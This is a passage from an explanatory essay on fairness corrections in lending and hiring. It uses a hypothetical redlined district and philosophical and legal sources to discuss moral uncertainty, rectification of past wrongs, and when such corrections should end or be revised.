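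William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend expected-value reasoning of this kind in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), but accept that some moral views cannot be compared directly. One response is to put the views on an equal footing, for instance by giving the best policy under each view a loss of 0 and the worst a loss of 1. With only two policies, this amounts to following whichever standard seems more likely to be correct. Using raw scores would have an expected loss of 0.4, and using adjusted scores 0.6. Someone who thinks that one kind of wrong is far more serious will reject the assumption that the views deserve an equal footing.

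A compromise can sometimes avoid the problem. Suppose the employer considers everyone who qualifies by either the raw or the adjusted score, much as the National Academies' committee suggested for referrals. The managers give this policy a penalty of 1 under equal treatment, because race still plays a part, and 3 under equal chances, because the employer may still favour high raw scores when it hires.

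| Way of comparing the standards | Raw scores | Adjusted scores | Either score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original costs | 4 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Equal treatment costs tripled | 4 | 7.2 | 3 |
| Both standards on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.27 |

The compromise scores best on all three scales, so the managers do not need to know which scale is right. They were lucky, because the compromise would have lost if it had scored almost as badly as the worst policy under both standards. The method also would not help someone who regards equal treatment as an absolute right. No finite penalty for unequal treatment would express that view, and an infinite penalty would make the view decide the outcome even if the managers thought it very unlikely to be correct.

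The managers could also include scepticism in their calculation. If no standard is correct, it is natural to give every policy a moral cost of 0. If the managers gave scepticism a credence of 0.3 and reduced their credences in the other two views proportionally, every expected cost would be multiplied by 0.7 and the policies would stay in the same order. Managers who found the sceptical argument fairly convincing would therefore still have a reason to choose as if one of the standards were correct.

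## When a correction should end or be revised

Managers who choose a correction while unsure which standard is right also have to decide how long to keep it, which depends on why they adopted it. A lender that adds missing repayments to its files can stop once credit bureaus record them. It is harder to say when a correction for a past wrong should end, because nobody can undo the wrong.

Suppose that for decades banks refused to lend to anyone in a certain district, however reliable they were. The refusals have stopped, but residents still have lower credit scores on average than people elsewhere. A lender that requires a score of 640 now adds 20 points to each resident's score.

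### What would complete a repair

A natural answer is that a correction is complete once people have what they would have had without the wrong. In *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974), Nozick defended a theory that supports this answer. He held that people are entitled to whatever they acquire justly or receive through just transfers, such as gifts and sales. When someone violates these rules, a principle of rectification requires a correction. Nozick opposed almost all redistribution by the state, but he allowed that past injustices might be great enough to require a more extensive state "in the short run".

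A full repair depends on historical information that is usually missing, so Nozick considered a rule of thumb. If victims of injustice usually end up worse off than they would have been, and the worst-off group is the most likely to include victims of the most serious wrongs or their descendants, then society might approximate a full repair by making that group as well off as possible. Nozick thought this rule might be implausible. It also has no natural end, since some group will always be worst off, whereas a full repair could in principle be finished.

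A rule of thumb can also stop working before the wrong has been repaired. Suppose 1,600 people in the region descend from those whom the banks refused, and 700 of them live in the district, which has 1,000 residents. All the residents get the extra points, including 300 who have no claim. A generation later there are still 1,600 descendants, but many have moved, and only 400 of the 1,000 residents are descendants. Most of the people who get the points now have no claim, and three quarters of those with a claim get nothing. The lender should change its rule, even though the wrong is no closer to being repaired.

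### Whether old claims fade

Few people think anyone could claim compensation for a wrong done a thousand generations ago. In *Ancient Wrongs and Modern Rights*, Sher (1981) proposed a principled reason for such a limit. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* explains it, a descendant's situation depends partly on the original wrong and partly on what the family has done or failed to do since. The more it depends on the family's choices, the weaker the claim becomes. If each generation's choices accounted for half of the loss it inherited, a loss of $80,000 would support a claim of $40,000 by the children, $20,000 by the grandchildren and $10,000 by the great-grandchildren.

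According to the encyclopedia, this reasoning makes little difference for the first couple of generations. Claims may also grow, because the wrongdoers' descendants inherit advantages that keep life chances unequal.

Descendants face another difficulty, which philosophers call the non-identity problem. If the banks had lent to a woman's grandparents, her parents might never have met, in which case she would not exist. So it is hard to claim that the refusals made her worse off. Sher and others later replied that the wrongdoers also failed to compensate her parents after she was conceived, and that this second wrong did make her worse off.

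Butt (2013), in *Inheriting rights to reparation*, builds on this reply but denies that claims fade. He argues that a wrongdoer who refuses to pay compensation commits a new wrong at every moment. In one of his examples, an offender owes money to a gambler who bets everything he has on each birthday and always loses. Ten years later, the offender still owes the money, even though the gambler would have lost it if he had been paid at the start, because the gambler could have asked for it again just after his latest bet. Butt concludes that the debt can rise while the offender refuses to pay, but cannot fall. The victim's heirs inherit the claim, since they would probably have inherited the money if the offender had paid just before the victim died.

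This is a good answer to an offender who is still refusing to pay, but not to a third party that did nothing wrong, such as the state. Butt allows such a party to consider how the victims are doing now and pay nothing if they have recovered. A bank that once refused the district's residents and never compensated them would still owe them even after they had caught up, but a lender founded last year could end its correction at that point.

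Even for the old bank, extra points are a poor form of compensation. They change the result only for residents who apply for a loan with an unadjusted score between 620 and 640. A family badly harmed by the refusals might get nothing because its members score 580 or do not want to borrow.

### Whether changed circumstances can cancel a wrong

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron thinks that an injustice can end without anyone repairing it. He developed this idea, the supersession thesis, mainly by considering land that settlers took from Māori in New Zealand. *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis* (Waldron, 2004) illustrates it with groups that each own a waterhole on a plain. Members of group F unjustly force their way to group G's waterhole and insist on sharing it, although they have their own. Then a drought dries up every waterhole in the area except G's. The members of F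 now have a right to share it, so justice requires the sharing that was unjust before the drought.

Something similar could happen in the district. Suppose outsiders bought homes there cheaply because the banks would not lend to residents, and the outsiders' grandchildren now live in them. Returning the homes to the original families might leave innocent people with nowhere to live, so the families may no longer have a right to the homes themselves.

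Many people object that this rewards wrongdoers who hold out for long enough. Waldron replies that time alone changes nothing: in his example the drought makes the difference, and other changes could make the original wrong worse. The thesis gives no reason to tolerate a present injustice. People should stop F's invasion while it is unjust, and the chance that it will later become legitimate may make stopping it more urgent. Waldron also argues that turning F away after the drought to deter other invaders would use one injustice to prevent another, like hanging an innocent man to deter criminals.

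These replies show that the thesis does not excuse the original wrong, but F still benefits from its invasion, and Waldron accepts that this may create bad incentives. Harrison (2021), in *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution*, offers a way to reduce the benefit by distinguishing restitution, which returns the thing itself, from reparation, which can include money or an apology. The drought may cancel G's right to have the waterhole to itself, but F can still owe reparation for the years of unjust use. Waldron also treats compensation for the original wrong as a separate question. A wrongdoer who had to pay for every year of delay would have much less reason to put off returning what it took.

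Lambrecht (2025), in *Supersession-Proof Reparations*, agrees that reparation can survive when restitution does not. He objects that Harrison makes reparation depend on an injury, so descendants must still overcome the non-identity problem and trace causes across generations. Lambrecht would base the claim on the wrong itself. For example, someone who secretly sleeps in a stranger's bed wrongs the owner, even if the owner loses nothing and never finds out. On this view, a bank could owe redress to an applicant it refused because of their address, even if they got a better loan elsewhere the next day. However, Lambrecht's argument concerns whether a claim exists, not how much redress is due, so a lender could not use it to decide how many points to add.

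Circumstances can also change back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes work by Lukas Meyer and Timothy Waligore that distinguishes final supersession from a dormant kind, in which the original claim can revive. If rain refilled F's own waterhole, G could again ask F's members to leave. An institution that ends a correction because circumstances have changed should therefore be ready to restart it if they change back.

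### Aims that look forward

A correction can instead aim at a present or future condition, regardless of what caused the current one. The UN convention on discrimination against women takes this approach to special measures. Schwöbel and Remmers note that it requires countries to end them once equality of opportunity and treatment has been achieved.

Repair and forward-looking aims can lead to different conclusions about the same people. If a new hospital brought well-paid jobs to the district and its residents caught up, a forward-looking correction would have achieved its aim, although the banks would have repaired nothing. If another district had equally low scores because its main employer had closed, its residents could have a forward-looking claim to help but no claim against the banks.

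Some researchers would make repair the purpose of the whole system. In *Algorithmic reparation*, Davis describes a proposal she developed with Apryl Williams and Michael Yang. They argue that research on fair algorithms relies on "algorithmic idealism", the belief that good data and precise mathematics can reveal a meritocracy hidden in society. They think no such meritocracy exists. In their view, designers should instead start with known inequalities, pay attention to people's group membership, and be willing to conclude that an algorithm is the wrong tool. Technical changes would often be a minor part of a larger solution led by the community.

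In the district, designers would first ask what residents lost and what could make up for it. Starting with these questions is better than starting with the score because designers might then choose grants over easier loans, which can hurt borrowers who default.

Davis's case against fairness research is weaker. She describes fairness as removing social differences so that models treat everyone the same, which leaves out corrections that openly use group membership, such as separate thresholds. She also takes the persistence of bias as evidence that fairness is not working, but bias might have been worse without this research. She gives no test for when redress is complete. Designers of a system that exists to provide redress especially need such a test, because the system would lose its purpose once it had succeeded, whereas an ordinary lender can drop a correction and keep lending.

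### Three stopping rules

An institution can set an end date in advance, or stop when a measurement reaches a certain level. It can also let the correction lapse at regular intervals unless someone gives fresh reasons to renew it. Suppose the gap in average scores between the district and everywhere else shrinks, stalls and then widens:

| Year | Gap before correction | Points added: fixed end in year 10 | Points added: until the gap is below 10 | Points added: renewal every five years |
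|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 25 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 15 | 0 | 20 | 15 |
| 15 | 15 | 0 | 20 | 20, for older residents only |
| 20 | 30 | 0 | 20 | 20, for older residents only |

The fixed date is simple because applicants can plan around it and the lender can apply it without measuring the gap. But the lender had to choose the date knowing only that the gap was 40 points. In this case, the correction ends while a 15-point gap remains, and the rule gives the lender no reason to act when the gap doubles.

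A measured condition depends on the facts, but the exact number chosen can greatly affect the result. A limit of "below 10" keeps the correction going for at least 20 years, while "15 or below" would have ended it in year 10. The rule also controls when the correction ends but not its size, so in years 10 and 15 the residents' adjusted average is five points above everyone else's.

Chance can also trigger the condition. Suppose the lender scores 200 residents a year, and their scores have a standard deviation of 50. The residents' measured average will typically be off by about 3.5 points. If the true gap stayed at 15 points, the lender would have an 8% chance of measuring a gap below 10 in any one year, and about a 56% chance of doing so at least once in ten years. Requiring two such results in a row would reduce the ten-year chance to about 5%.

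Periodic renewal requires the managers to explain the gap as well as measure it. In year 15, they might find that it is 28 points among residents over 50, many of whom the banks once refused, and 2 points among an equal number of younger residents. They could then limit the correction to the older group. By year 20, the gap might have widened because a factory closed and many young residents lost their jobs. The lender would have reason to add points for these residents if it wanted to narrow the gap, but not if it only wanted to make up for the banks' refusals.

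Renewal can fail if managers copy out their old reasons, or if they end a useful correction by not holding a review. Renewal works better alongside a measured condition, because reviewers then have to explain why they are departing from a target they set in advance. A fixed end date is best when the cause of the bias has a known end. For instance, if a credit bureau's error will drop out of every file after seven years, the correction can end then too.

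### The 25-year expectation in Grutter

University admissions in the United States tested an end date in practice. In *Grutter v. Bollinger* (2003), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the University of Michigan's law school could consider applicants' race. The school sought the future educational benefits of a diverse student body and did not defend the policy as compensation for past discrimination.

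The Court required such policies to be limited in time, and suggested that universities could use end dates and periodic reviews. It also expected that racial preferences would no longer be necessary in 25 years. This was partly an extrapolation from the 25 years since Justice Lewis Powell first approved the use of race for the sake of diversity, during which the number of minority applicants with high grades and test scores had risen.

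The policies did not last until 2028. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Court ruled against the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the programmes lacked a "logical end point". Neither university believed it could stop considering race by 2028, but both argued that they would stop once they had enough diversity without it, and that they reviewed their policies regularly. Roberts answered that courts could not measure several of the universities' goals, that aiming for a particular racial balance was unlawful, and that reviews could not make an unconstitutional practice constitutional. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, rejected the idea that racial inequality would end at a predictable time.

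The ruling shows the trouble with an end date that is only an expectation. The Court in 2003 had not explained what should happen if its 25-year forecast was wrong, so supporters could revise it if progress was slow, while opponents could treat it as a deadline. The ruling does not show whether a firm end date would have saved the programmes, since the majority also objected that they disadvantaged some applicants because of race and relied on stereotypes.

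The ruling also makes it hard for American universities to use a measured condition. Judges could easily measure the share of students from each race, but a university may not aim for a particular share. The Court left room for race-based remedies for specific, identified discrimination that broke the law. Such a remedy has a clearer end because it responds to a particular violation.

### Judging the procedure

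Measured conditions and periodic reviews are useful only if an institution can tell whether its correction is working. In *Algorithmic Fairness and the Situated Dynamics of Justice*, Fazelpour, Lipton and Danks report that the political theorist Jon Elster doubts institutions can usually do this. Applicants and other institutions respond to a policy in ways nobody can fully predict, and a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Supporters of a policy can also look for a causal model that justifies it. Elster would therefore judge the decision procedure by whether it removes known obstacles to good decisions, such as prejudice and systematic errors of reasoning, and then mostly accept the results.

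In the district, this could mean choosing reviewers who gain nothing from either decision and making sure they hear from residents and from people the lender refused elsewhere. Both precautions are sensible whatever else the lender does.

Fazelpour and colleagues think that Elster relies too much on procedure. Elster admits that a good procedure can still produce results that should be overturned, but people can identify such results only by judging outcomes. They also argue that he still relies on judging outcomes himself, because calling a way of reasoning biased presupposes some standard of a good decision.

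### Judging the whole path

Fazelpour and colleagues would judge a policy's whole trajectory, meaning the path that the policy and its social effects take over time. They consider its timing, its robustness and how people represent it.

A policy can be better in the short run and worse in the long run. Suppose one policy starts with a gap of 20 points, cuts it to 5 in the second year and then makes no more progress. Another starts with the same gap and cuts it by 4 points a year until it disappears. If the lender adds up the yearly gaps, the first policy has the smaller total for the first eight years, the totals are equal after nine, and the second policy has the smaller total from then on. But someone who applies in the third year faces a gap of 5 points under the first policy and 12 under the second, and does not benefit from the later improvement.

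Fazelpour and colleagues also object to simply adding up each year's results, because institutions can learn and change course. A lender might approve some applicants it is unsure about now to find out whether its correction works, much as a clinical trial accepts some risk to patients so that doctors can treat later ones better. The first years' results do not include the value of what the lender learns.

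A policy is robust if it works under a wide range of conditions. Jessica Dai, Fazelpour and Lipton simulated a job market in which only some employers followed a rule of equal outcome. The benefit to the disadvantaged group fell quickly as more employers ignored the rule, so when half of the employers complied, the group received less than half of the benefit. Some versions of the rule were more robust but tended to segregate the workforce, with disadvantaged applicants going to the employers that complied and advantaged applicants to the rest.

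People's responses can also make a correction ineffective. Lipton and colleagues studied formulas that had to admit men and women at equal rates without using sex as an input. With real data on computer science admissions, the formulas favoured applicants in subfields where women were better represented. This hurt women in the most male-dominated subfields and gave all applicants a reason to misreport their interests. If enough applicants did so, the formulas would no longer equalise admission rates.

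Representation concerns what people include when they model a policy's effects. A lender that studies only applicants' scores will miss residents who avoid banks. Fazelpour and colleagues regard such choices as partly moral and recommend involving people with different aims and views of the situation.

These ideas can help reviewers notice problems that a yearly fairness metric would miss. They help less with the final decision, because Fazelpour and colleagues offer no general way to weigh harm to people now against benefits to people later.

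### Stating goals, metrics and later effects

Schwöbel and Remmers propose a more structured method, which they call dynamic fairness modelling. An institution first states its ethical goal in ordinary language, then chooses a metric that captures it, and finally models how each possible policy would affect that metric over time. Critics can then challenge the goal, the metric or the forecast separately.

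Their main example is quotas for women on company boards. Several European countries require 30 to 40% of board members to be women, and Norway introduced a 40% minimum in 2006. A 2013 report for the European Commission gave three goals for such measures: helping women compete for opportunities, limiting the effects of unequal family responsibilities on their careers, and balancing the membership of powerful bodies.

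The goal of balance suggests measuring whether outcomes are equal. Schwöbel and Remmers treat equality as a long-term target, because governments usually give companies several years to meet a quota. People can agree on this target and still disagree about how to reach it. In a 2010 survey, 77% of Europeans wanted more women in management, but only 19% favoured legally imposed quotas.

The forecast is the hardest step. Quotas can create role models and make women more willing to compete for senior jobs, but they can also lead colleagues to assume that women appointed under them are less competent. Schwöbel and Remmers argue that a quota has not removed the cause of the inequality if companies still need it every time they appoint someone. They therefore revise the goal to equality that lasts without a quota.

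A government deciding whether to end a quota should therefore estimate what would happen without it. Suppose women hold 40% of board seats in both the first and tenth years of a quota, but without it would have held 15% in the first year and 38% in the tenth. By the tenth year, the quota is almost unnecessary. If women would still have held only 15% without it, ending the quota would probably reverse most of the gain, and the government would also need to work on the causes of the low share. A government cannot observe the share without the quota directly, but it could look at similar companies that the law does not cover, or at how many companies exceed the minimum.

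Some models support using a temporary correction in this way. Lily Hu and Yiling Chen found that a short-term policy that considers group membership could lead a labour market to a lasting state that group-blind rules can maintain. The best policy can also depend on the length of the forecast. In a model by Hoda Heidari and Jon Kleinberg, the best policy used positive action only when future generations were counted as well as the current one, because successful parents passed advantages on to their children.

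Schwöbel and Remmers acknowledge that good forecasts are hard to make and that following people for years raises privacy problems. They think the method suits governments better than companies, which often plan over shorter periods and may not aim to change society. The board example also relies on the disputed assumption that women and men would choose similar careers if they were equally free.

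Stillwell (2026), in *Dynamic Fairness*, goes further and proposes AI systems that adapt as society's understanding of justice changes. Stillwell combines causal reasoning with adaptive mechanisms, illustrates the proposal with synthetic examples, and acknowledges significant risks and practical difficulties. One problem is deciding whose understanding of justice the system should follow. If it tracked majority opinion, it could drop a minority's protection just when the majority turned against them. If it adjusted continuously, a person might never have to defend the change.

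### What revision costs

Each revision can give people with identical records different results because they applied at different times. If the lender ends its correction at the end of the year, a resident with an unadjusted score of 625 can get a loan in December, but a neighbour with an identical record cannot get one in January. This is a real drawback, but it cannot justify keeping a correction forever, because the lender would keep treating residents and outsiders differently after the reason for doing so had gone.

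The lender could soften the change by removing four points a year for five years. Each January, only residents in a four-point range would lose out, instead of everyone between 620 and 640 at once. Gradual removal makes sense when the reason for a correction has slowly weakened, but much less sense when the correction was a mistake from the start. The American transplant network, for example, banned the old kidney formulas outright and later backdated patients' waiting time.

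Frequent revision also makes an institution less predictable. Applicants cannot easily prepare for a rule that may change before they apply, and staff have to test and explain each new version. Frequent changes can make the correction harder to evaluate, too. For example, a lender that predicts repayment over two years but changes its formula every year will replace each version before it has full results for any borrower.

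Checking a correction usually requires data about the groups it affects. Our lender can use addresses, but lenders often lack data on race. To measure long-term effects, researchers may also need to link people's records over many years, so a leak or misuse could do more harm. An independent body could hold the linked records and publish only group totals. Where even that is impossible, a fixed end date becomes more attractive, because an institution can at least apply it without collecting group data.

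### What a record of reasons should contain

Reviewers cannot tell whether the reasons for a correction still hold unless someone wrote them down. For the district, the record might look like this:

| Entry | The lender's answer |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To make up for the banks' past refusals, not to close every gap in scores |
| Evidence | Bank files showing the refusals, and a 40-point gap in average scores, with the date and source of each |
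| People | All current residents, because the lender cannot yet identify the families whom the banks refused |
| Standard of fairness | The chosen standard, with results under its main rivals |
| Size | 20 points, because the lender attributes half of the gap to the refusals |
| Cost | More defaults for the lender, or fewer loans for people elsewhere if its funds are limited |
| Expected effects | A gap below 25 points by year 5, without a rise in residents' defaults |
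| End or revision | A review every five years, or sooner if the gap is below 10 points for two years in a row |
| Default | The correction lapses if nobody renews it, and new evidence can restart it |
| Objections | The arguments of managers and applicants who disagreed, and the replies |

The entry on purpose matters most in year 20, after the factory closes. If the record gave the purpose only as "fairness", the managers could justify almost any response to the wider gap. The entry on size is a specific claim that the managers can check, and better evidence might show that the refusals caused a quarter of the original gap instead of half.

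An institution should date each entry in its public record and keep the old version when it changes one. The US Employment Service adjusted test scores to serve productivity and equity, but the National Academies' committee later defended the practice mainly by citing the test's errors. A public, dated record would have let job seekers see that the justification had changed and ask whether the new one supported an adjustment of the same size.
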